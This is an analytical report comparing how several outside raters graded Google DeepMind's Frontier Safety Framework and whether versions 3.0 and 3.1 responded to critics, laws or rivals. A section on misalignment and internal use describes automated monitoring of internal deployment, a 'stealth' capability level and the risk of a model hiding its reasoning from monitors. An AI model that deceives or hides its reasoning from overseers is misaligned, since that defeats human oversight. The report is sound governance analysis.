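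Google published its documentation more promptly than in 2025. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, describes the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's longer safety report, also from October, covers monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts, controls on the model and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

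The staged launch would not raise Google's Transparency Index score, because Google already has the point for disclosing its release stages. The documentation could add several points if it names the outside testers or compares results with and without safeguards. The restriction and the account monitoring would have counted as evidence on misuse prevention under AI Lab Watch's criteria if Stein-Perlman had still been updating the site.

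## Where the verdicts differ and why

The table below lists the main verdicts on Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index has two rows because its panel has graded the company under two versions of the framework.

| Rater | Date | What it rated | Framework version | Google DeepMind's result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Assessment ended before February 2026 | Text of the framework | 3.0 | 20% | 5th of 12 |
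| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Evidence to June 3, 2026 | Whole company | 3.1 | C (2.01) | 3rd of 9 |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Evidence to November 8, 2025 | Whole company | 3.0 | C (2.08) | 3rd of 8 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 13, 2025 | Plans and conduct | 2.0 | 21% | 2nd of 7 |
| GovAI member, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* | 2026 | Text of the framework | 3.1 | "A meaningful improvement", no score | None |
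| Wan and colleagues | Published December 2025 | Public disclosure | None | 41 out of 100 | 5th of 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence to December 31, 2024 | Promises to the White House | None | 77% | 3rd of 16 |

The Index's overall grade averages six areas, only one of which is the safety framework. A panel of outside experts grades each area from A+ to F. The figure beside each overall grade is the average in grade points, on a scale where a C starts at 2.0 and a B- at 2.7. The Future of Life Institute mentions a July 2026 update of SaferAI's ratings, so the 20% in SaferAI's paper may be out of date.

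The percentages don't share a scale, so SaferAI's 20% can't be compared directly with the 77% for promises to the White House. Ranks are easier to compare, but they depend on which other companies a rater includes. Only five companies appear in all three of the SaferAI, AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch rankings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Among those five, Google ranks fourth in SaferAI's ratings, third in the Index and second at AI Lab Watch. Anthropic is first and xAI last in all three rankings, which differ only in where they place Google relative to Meta and OpenAI.

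### Meta's one-point lead

SaferAI scored Meta and Google about the same, at 21% and 20%. But AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google 21%, and in the latest Index Meta has a D+ (1.32) and Google a C (2.01).

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI explains why its ratings differ from others'. It says that Meta makes firmer promises about risk modelling and monitoring, while Google uses more discretionary language, and that other raters also count safety research and model cards. SaferAI therefore considers the ratings complementary.

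SaferAI's scores match its comments on the two frameworks. It gave Meta 41% for risk modelling and Google 13%, a difference worth almost three points of the total. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help, and lists abilities a model would need. Google doesn't publish its scenarios, but it leads Meta by seven points on risk treatment. Meta leads by one point overall because fairly large differences in both directions mostly cancel out.

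SaferAI's explanation of the other ratings is less complete. At AI Lab Watch, research accounts for only about a quarter of the 16-point gap between Google and Meta. Nearly half comes from risk assessment, where Google scored 29% and Meta 1%. Meta scored low there mainly because it showed little public evidence of testing its models for dangerous abilities. A company can describe its threat modelling well and still show little testing, so SaferAI and AI Lab Watch could both be right about Meta.

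The Index's separate grades for safety frameworks are harder to reconcile with SaferAI's scores. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, three steps lower. The panel graded the same sort of document as SaferAI, under SaferAI's own four headings and, as far as the dates show, in the same versions. The difference between text and practice therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between the two raters.

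The panel's report called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive, but objected that Meta set the trigger for safeguards too high and didn't make clear who makes the decisions. SaferAI's method can't account for a trigger being set too high, so here the two raters do disagree about what makes a framework good. A precise rule that takes effect too late shouldn't be rated above a vague one that might take effect in time, but it is hard to tell from outside which kind of rule a company has.

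Google may also have benefited from answering a survey that the institute sent to companies for that edition, which Meta didn't do. Experts who know a company's research may also read its framework more generously.

By July 2026, Meta's C- was only one step below Google's C. Meta had published a new framework in April that SaferAI's paper doesn't cover.

### Google and OpenAI without the research score

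SaferAI and the Index both put OpenAI ahead of Google, but AI Lab Watch put Google ahead, largely because of Google's score for safety research.

Removing the research category shows how much the order depends on it. Research carries 14% of the weight and gives Google 7.8 of its 21.0 points. The other categories carry 86%, so dividing what is left by 0.86 puts the score back on a scale of 100:

(21.0 − 7.8) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 15.3

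The table applies the same calculation to other companies. The last column also removes planning, where Google led too. All figures are percentages.

| | With all categories | Without research | Without research or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.5 | 20.9 | 21.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 21.0 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI | 17.4 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If research is left out, Google stays second, but its lead over OpenAI shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.1. If planning is left out too, OpenAI moves ahead, and the top three are in the same order as in the Index. OpenAI would also overtake Google if only research were left out and information sharing counted for 14 instead of 8.

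In the last version of the site, research accounted for nearly all of Google's remaining lead of about two points. Google's total had also fallen to about 20.5%, which is probably why SaferAI quotes AI Lab Watch's score for Google as 20%.

A rating that leaves out research suits a reader who wants to know how well Google protects people from Gemini. Including research makes sense for a reader who wants to know which company does most to make AI safer in general.

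SaferAI gives governance a quarter of the weight, while AI Lab Watch has no category for it. Governance is Google's worst dimension in SaferAI's rating, at 12%. Without it, Google and Meta would tie for third place with about 23%, and G42 would drop to 20%. OpenAI would still be far ahead of Google with 33%. So governance explains why Google is fifth in SaferAI's ranking, but not why it is behind OpenAI.

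### An improved framework with a lower grade

The GovAI member welcomed version 3.1 overall, but a few months later the Index's grade for Google's safety framework fell from C+ to C. The panel that gave the C+ had evidence up to November 2025, when version 3.0 was current, and the panel that gave the C graded version 3.1.

Google's retreat from its pause commitments is one possible explanation, but the timing doesn't fit well. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer noted that Google had effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Yet Google weakened its wording on pausing in version 2.0 and dropped it in version 3.0, and the panel still gave version 3.0 a C+.

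Anthropic's grade is further evidence against this explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one panelist wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel credited the company with detailed definitions and risk tiers, and with outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures. Dropping a pause commitment clearly didn't determine a company's grade, though the debate about Anthropic may have made reviewers read Google's wording more closely.

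The panel had also changed slightly, from eight members to seven. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. Not every member grades every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how this affected the grades, but the effect could be large enough to matter. If five people graded the frameworks, replacing one B with a C would lower the average by 0.2 points.

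Even a much smaller change could have lowered the letter. The institute appears to round scores down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for an overall score of 2.66, and a B- starts at 2.7. If it does the same for each area, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and a C covers scores from 2.0 to just under 2.3. Google's framework score may therefore have fallen by as little as 0.01 points or by almost 0.7. The institute is also inconsistent about OpenAI's overall score of 2.28, which it lists as a C in its summary table and as a C+ in the text.

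Reviewers may also have expected more. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave them a summary of new American state laws alongside the EU's Code of Practice, and told them to treat the laws as background rather than a marking scheme. One of the laws, Illinois's SB 315, requires a yearly independent audit, and the institute found no audit function in Google's framework. AI models had also become much more capable since the previous edition, so the same safeguards could reasonably have looked less adequate.

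Rising expectations would explain why xAI's framework fell from D+ to D even though xAI hadn't updated it since August 2025. They don't explain why OpenAI kept its C+ with a framework from April 2025. Anthropic's and Meta's grades rose, but they had published new frameworks, and the panel may have thought these improved more than Google's did.

None of these explanations accounts for the fall by itself. A grade can move by one step when the text stays the same, as xAI's did, so Google's one-step fall is weak evidence that its framework got worse.

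The Index's comments also have little to do with what Google changed in version 3.1. The institute lists new coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as Google's recent progress, but Google had added all three by September 2025. The highlights don't include the changes the GovAI member liked best, which were the tracked capability levels and the higher security standard.

The two verdicts are compatible because a framework can improve and still be mediocre. The GovAI member compared version 3.1 with the version before it, while the panel compared it with an absolute standard. The faults the GovAI member listed, including thin governance and little outside accountability, would help explain a C.

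### Agreement and disagreement on five issues

**Breadth of risks.** SaferAI rated Google highly for the risks it covers, but a panelist for the Index complained that leading companies have an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and don't discuss how they choose risks. SaferAI made a similar criticism of Google's reasons for leaving risks out.

SaferAI and the Index disagree about which harms a safety framework should prevent. SaferAI is concerned with catastrophes, while the Index also counts harm that people say AI products have already caused. Its reviewers cited lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, including cases that connect Google with the chatbot company Character.ai. The Index's previous edition also advised Google to adapt its cyber thresholds to "volume-based risk", which presumably means the damage from many small attacks. Google's threshold refers to high-impact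 attacks, so a model that made minor fraud far more common might never reach it.

**Measurable thresholds.** There is much less disagreement here. SaferAI, the Index and the GovAI member all want Google to define its thresholds more precisely.

However, the Index's panel and SaferAI both want a framework to require the company to act on its numbers, not just to include them. xAI's framework has several numbers, but the Index's panel gave it a D, partly because no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. SaferAI gave xAI only 5% for risk treatment.

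The Index also asks Google for thresholds that rise in tiers, which version 3.1 partly provides. The panel may have overlooked the new lower tier or thought that two tiers without clear definitions were little better than one.

SaferAI, the Index and the GovAI member all complain that Google doesn't say who can stop a release. SaferAI was reading version 3.0 and the others version 3.1, so the short governance section Google added in between didn't solve the problem.

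Their demands differ in strength. Google could answer the GovAI member's questions about who decides by writing a paragraph. The Index calls for a body that can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, which might require Google to change how it makes decisions. OpenAI shows why the difference matters, because its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group it names. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on one criterion for this group, but the Index recommends ending the leaders' power to overrule it.

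Much of the apparent conflict over outside review comes from comparing promises with practice. Google told Stanford that its outside testers wrote their reports independently. None of the twelve companies' frameworks contains a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so SaferAI gave them all zero on that criterion. Google may therefore already let outside testers report independently without having committed to doing so in future.

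The raters also differ on paying outside testers. The Index's reviewers treat Google's payments to testers as a limit on their independence, and the 2025 edition also objected that Google selects them. SaferAI wants companies to hire external auditors, whom the companies would normally pay. Payment alone seems a weak objection, since serious testing takes time and somebody has to fund it. Google's choice of testers matters more, especially when it doesn't name them.

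**Pause commitments.** METR credited version 3.0 with conditions for halting because it looked for any relevant passage. SaferAI marked the same version down because it wanted a clear promise to stop. The GovAI member didn't discuss pausing, and AI Lab Watch has no category for it.

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about whether a company should stop when its rivals don't. The Index's panel wants a unilateral promise, because a promise that depends on competitors fails when competition is fiercest. SaferAI also worries that relative standards could weaken safety across the industry, but it mentions the opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause,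 but the institute points out that such offers from AI companies depend on others stopping too.

The institute's own position also affects the Index. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A reader who opposes that call has reason to discount part of the grade for information sharing.

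### How the raters depend on one another

Several of the groups that rated the framework share evidence, criteria or people, so when they make the same criticism, they may not be confirming it independently.

The closest connection is between SaferAI and the Index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to organise the Index's section on safety frameworks, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The institute's reviewers then choose the grades themselves. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in Google's framework, the institute's staff might still find it, but a reviewer who relied on the prepared evidence could easily miss it too. The choice of indicators also matters, because a panel given separate headings for risk officers, audits and board oversight will probably notice that Google's framework says little about them.

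The Index also starts from AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, to which the institute added later publications and companies that Stein-Perlman had left out. If the original list was missing a kind of research that Google does well, both ratings could undervalue that work. The Index also uses safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. Two of them come from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which also publishes the Transparency Index.

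The panel and the reviewer of version 3.1 are also connected through GovAI. Trager, the panel's new member, is International Governance Lead there, and the reviewer works there too. Nothing suggests that they coordinated their views, and they needn't have agreed, since GovAI's staff publish their own opinions. But the panel and the reviewer have some familiarity with each other's thinking.

Raters can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. The panel put Meta's framework three steps below Google's in 2025, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally. The 2026 panel had AI Lab Watch's research list, which scored Google much higher than OpenAI for research, but it gave OpenAI a D+ and Google a D for existential safety, the area of the Index that includes such research. That area also covers strategy and internal monitoring, so the grades don't show that the panel preferred OpenAI's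 research, but they do suggest that its members weren't simply copying the ratings they drew on.

SaferAI, the Index and the GovAI member all criticise Google's governance, but because of the overlap between them, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent readings would be. The overlap matters less for this criticism, which anyone can check against the text of version 3.1, than for judgements that are harder to check, such as whether Google's safeguards are adequate for the risks its models pose.

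## Whether Google changed anything in response

Google has revised its framework three times since outsiders began criticising it, and several of the changes resemble what critics had asked for. No public evidence shows that a rating caused any of them. New laws and competitors' frameworks usually explain the changes at least as well. Google moved away from what the raters wanted on named decision-makers and pausing.

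If a revision to the framework resembles an outside critic's suggestion, that is weak evidence that the critic prompted it, because a company can adopt an idea for many reasons. A revision counts as a response only if the criticism came first, the new text matches it closely, and other causes explain the change less well.

Version 3.1 defines "internal deployment", a term that the outside reviewers of Google's scheming safety case found unclear. That version came out before their paper, so the definition could be a response only if Google had seen a draft. The Future of Life Institute published its latest recommendations, including an executive risk officer and an independent audit, in July 2026. Google hasn't revised the framework since, so the current version can't be a response to them.

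### Eight recommendations and what became of them

The table covers advice that critics gave before version 3.0 or 3.1 of the framework. GovAI's 2024 rubric and SaferAI's 65 criteria, in use by July 2025, apply to every company, so Google may not have read them as advice to itself. The quotations come from Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1, except for one from version 1.0.

| Recommendation | Source | Google's text | Result |
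|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | SaferAI, by July 2025 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" in both versions | Unmet, and reversed for AI research, where 3.0 removed a figure |
| A named decision-maker | GovAI rubric, 2024; SaferAI, by July 2025 | "the appropriate governance function" in both | Reversed: 2.0 named three councils |
| Independent audit | GovAI rubric, 2024; SaferAI, by July 2025 | "an assessment of our adherence to the Framework" in both, with no assessor named | Unmet |
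| Rules for internal use | Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Approval for "large scale internal deployments" in 3.0 and "high-risk internal deployments" in 3.1 | Partly met: misuse risks are exempt |
| Safeguards against misaligned models | Stein-Perlman, 2024 | "illustrative only" in 3.0; "periodic residual risk assessments" in 3.1 | Partly met |
| Stronger security | Stein-Perlman, 2025 | Level 2 for misuse risks in 3.0; level 2+ in 3.1 | Partly met: he wanted level 3 |
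| A firm promise to pause | SaferAI, by July 2025 | No sentence on putting a model on hold in either | Reversed: 1.0 had "would put on hold" |
| Cyber thresholds that count many small attacks | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | "high impact cyber attacks" in both | Unmet |

The advice on cyber thresholds is the clearest test of whether Google was responding to raters rather than to the law. The Future of Life Institute gave this advice to Google specifically, four months before version 3.1, and nothing in the institute's later summary of AI laws calls for the same change. Google kept the definition word for word. It may have considered the idea and rejected it, since a threshold for severe harm arguably shouldn't depend on petty fraud.

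### Misalignment and internal use

Google's treatment of misaligned models changed more than anything else in the table, and the changes did not all go in the same direction. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that an automated monitor "may be applied" in high-stakes internal use. In version 3.1, it turned the lower of the two instrumental reasoning levels into the stealth TCL, with almost the same definition, and added rules for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind now writes that if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without extra safeguards, such as monitoring, "these will be applied". This commitment is firmer, although Google still judges what is unacceptable.

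The same revision moved this ability down from a critical capability level to a tracked one, so a model that reaches it doesn't need a safety case. It also removed the higher level, at which monitoring a model's reasoning is no longer enough. Google now expects misalignment to become severe at its AI research thresholds instead. This makes sense if a model has to be very good at AI research before it can do severe damage on its own initiative. But a model might learn to hide its reasoning well before then, and version 3.1 has no threshold for that.

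Stein-Perlman raised both misalignment and internal use in 2024, and Rohin Shah acknowledged in reply that Google would have to address them. His reply is the best evidence of how Google took the criticism. Nine months later, version 2.0 added a section on deceptive models. Version 3.0 extended safety reviews to internal use at the AI research thresholds, where Shah had said it would matter.

In that sequence, the change came after the criticism and matched it. There is weaker evidence that the criticism caused the change, because Shah already had an explanation for why Google had started with misuse. He seems to have been describing a plan rather than conceding a point. The criticism did lead Google to disclose its intentions earlier than it would have through the framework.

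The later switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployments doesn't match any particular complaint. Google defines high-risk uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research, as those that could enable severe threat scenarios. This is a better test than size, because a small team could give a model access to critical systems. It is also harder to check, since an outsider could in principle count users but can't easily tell which uses Google considers high-risk.

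### The laws fit the wording better

Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, the month before version 3.0 came out. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Version 3.0 added manipulation, the only one of the four that the framework didn't already cover. Its passage on yearly reviews also used the code's term "systemic risk", which version 3.1 replaces with "significant and severe risk".

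California's governor signed SB 53 a week after version 3.0 appeared, so the law is a better explanation for version 3.1. The table lists provisions of the two texts, as the institute quotes or summarises them, beside what Google added in version 3.1.

| Source | Provision | New in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Define responsibilities for risk "across all organizational levels" | Responsibilities allocated "across all levels of the organization" |
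| SB 53 | Governance practices "to ensure implementation of these processes" | A structure "to ensure the robust implementation of the processes" |
| SB 53 | Danger thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | Tracked capability levels |
| SB 53 | Serious incidents can include unauthorized changes to model weights, as well as theft | Security against "unauthorized modification" of weights |
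| EU code | Security measures against insider threats | Security level 2+, partly aimed at insiders |

Two of the three sentences in Google's governance section therefore closely follow legal requirements. This would explain why the section disappointed the raters. A company writing for regulators needs to state that it has allocated responsibilities, but the raters wanted to know who has them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google later moved its 90-person responsibility team to global affairs, but this doesn't show who has those responsibilities either.

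The law could also explain a change that went against the raters' advice. Under version 3.0, an updated model needed a further risk assessment if it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. SaferAI had complained that Google tested too rarely, and this condition allows Google to test less. But the condition closely resembles the EU code's rule for when a company must update its safety report on a model. If Google had been revising the framework mainly to please raters, it would have had little reason to make this change.

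Legal pressure doesn't explain everything. The EU code also requires companies to assign oversight and assurance roles, which Google's framework doesn't mention. Google may have described these roles in documents for regulators, since the code requires signatories to keep detailed records and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Raters may also have influenced the people who wrote these rules, and so passed some ideas to Google indirectly, but the framework's wording isn't enough to establish this.

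The Future of Life Institute doesn't claim credit for the revisions. It notes that Google and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near".

### Rivals, research and stronger models

Competitors' frameworks explain Google's lower tier of thresholds about as well as the law does. Three rivals already had the graded thresholds SaferAI wanted when Google published version 3.1. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has "High" and "Critical" levels. Anthropic's compliance framework, updated in March 2026, has two tiers for each of four risks. Meta published a framework with three risk levels ten days before version 3.1.

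Anthropic's framework is the most likely model because Google links to it. A footnote near the start of each version lists work that informed Google DeepMind's framework, and in version 3.1 Google DeepMind added Anthropic's page about its SB 53 compliance framework. The footnote doesn't list SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute or AI Lab Watch. The closest thing to a rater on the list is METR, which compares frameworks but doesn't grade them.

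Google's own research is another plausible cause, especially of the manipulation threshold. Flynn and colleagues write that the threshold builds on the company's work on how generative AI manipulates people. SaferAI also wants companies to cover manipulation. Google therefore had reasons from research, law and a rater to add the threshold, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most.

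Of Google's revisions, the addition of security level 2+ most closely matches a rater's reasoning. Stein-Perlman had worried about theft by criminals, and the new level adds protection against "well-resourced non-state external actors". But Google's models had also become more dangerous, which was sufficient reason to strengthen security whether or not Google was responding to him.

Google's explanations for its security levels make it less likely that it changed its mind. In version 3.0, it justified level 2 by arguing that would-be biological attackers are poor thieves and that higher security against cyber misuse probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. It now uses both arguments, almost word for word, to justify level 2+. If Stein-Perlman's argument about criminals had persuaded Google, the explanations would probably show some sign of it. Instead, Google seems to have added a new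 requirement to its old rationale.

### The reasons Google gives

Flynn and colleagues attribute version 3.0 to "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", evolving best practice, and work with experts in industry, academia and government. In a note added to their announcement in April 2026, Google says the new tier will help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". Neither the announcement nor the note names an outside rater.

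The announcement doesn't mention the ratings, but this is only weak evidence that they had no effect. It doesn't mention the EU code or SB 53 either, though Google evidently had both in mind. Companies seldom credit their critics, and "experts across industry, academia and government" could include some of the people who graded the framework.

Google added a log of changes, which SaferAI had found missing. Version 3.0 listed only the dates of earlier versions, but version 3.1 lists six changes. SaferAI's complaint refers to events of February 2026, so Google had only eleven weeks at most to respond to it. The log could also be a response to the EU code, which has rules on updating frameworks.

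The log would not satisfy SaferAI in any case. It gives no reasons for the changes, and all six entries describe additions or improvements. It omits the lost misalignment level, the narrower rule on reassessing updated models, and a new exemption for low-risk releases to a few trusted outside testers. Google may skip the full capability assessment for such a release if it judges that the release would be acceptable even for a model at a danger threshold. Google also used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it. A reader relying on the log would think that version 3.1 only strengthened the framework.

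### What Google told the Future of Life Institute

Shah's comments in 2024 remain the most detailed public reply to a rater from anyone at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the company denied breaking its promises, then published the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. That suggests embarrassment can lead the company to publish a document sooner, though Google may have been about to publish this one anyway.

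Google has been more forthcoming in the AI Safety Index's company survey. It answered for the December 2025 edition and again in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies 35 questions and got replies from five. The 2026 survey went out three days after Google published version 3.1.

In its answers to the institute's form, Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as among the outsiders who had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before release. Stanford's researchers and British lawmakers had faulted Google in 2025 for not naming its testers. The simplest explanation for the disclosure is that the form asked for the names, though it is also the strongest evidence that raters got Google to do something.

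Google also said the testers used the model without the safety filters relevant to their subject and could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a limit. It said that it didn't log what they typed, that it checks testers for commercial and governance ties, and that it never makes their payment depend on their conclusions.

Google controls what the public learns from these tests. It publishes its own summary of the main findings and has "the final say" on what goes into the model card. OpenAI, by contrast, told the institute that some of its testers may publish independently. Google had told Stanford that outside testers write their reports independently. That is compatible with Google editing the public version, but the editing makes it less reassuring.

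Google made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. In another answer on the form, it chose the option stating that its documentation described all such changes, but it admitted in its explanation that the model card hadn't mentioned them. It added that its full safety reports go into more detail, and that it considered the earlier Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship for the purposes of the framework.

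The institute asked whether companies have a written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeds their own limit for acceptable risk, even if they don't plan to release it. Google pointed to the passage in its framework where it says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments. It was much firmer about implementation, calling the framework "fully implemented and operational". In the evidence sheet for the expert panel, the institute listed implementation as "in progress", a weaker claim than Google's. Neither version comes with independent proof.

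Google also shared its internal whistleblowing policy with the institute, though the framework still doesn't mention one. Telling a rater about a practice is easier than promising to keep it, and Google can change its survey answers every year.

### What ratings seem able to change

The average score in Stanford's ratings rose by almost ten points after companies could respond to their provisional results, which is the clearest measurement of a rating's effect on companies. The increase shows that companies will disclose more when a rater asks specific questions and points depend on the answers, but it doesn't show that they made their models any safer.

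Pausing is a harder case, because a promise to stop could burden a company far more than adding a paragraph to a model card. SaferAI and the Index's panel both favour such promises, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned theirs. The penalty was small, and Anthropic's grade for its framework rose in the edition after it did so. A company watching the grades would therefore have had little reason to keep its own promise.

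Google's omission is odd because it has accepted similar conditions elsewhere. In Seoul, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. As a signatory of the EU code, it has also agreed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Restating those promises in the framework would seem to require little more of Google. But it may want to avoid a public rule that could expose it to fines in California, or it may no longer want to be bound if competitors carry on.

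Google's next revision will be a better test of whether the ratings influence it than the last two were. Google has published a new version every seven to nine months, and version 3.1 was more than seven months old in early December 2026. Adding an independent audit would satisfy the Future of Life Institute but would be weak evidence of the institute's influence, because Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year. Giving an internal body the power to halt a deployment without the executives' consent would be much stronger evidence, because the institute has asked for it and none of the laws the institute summarises requires it.
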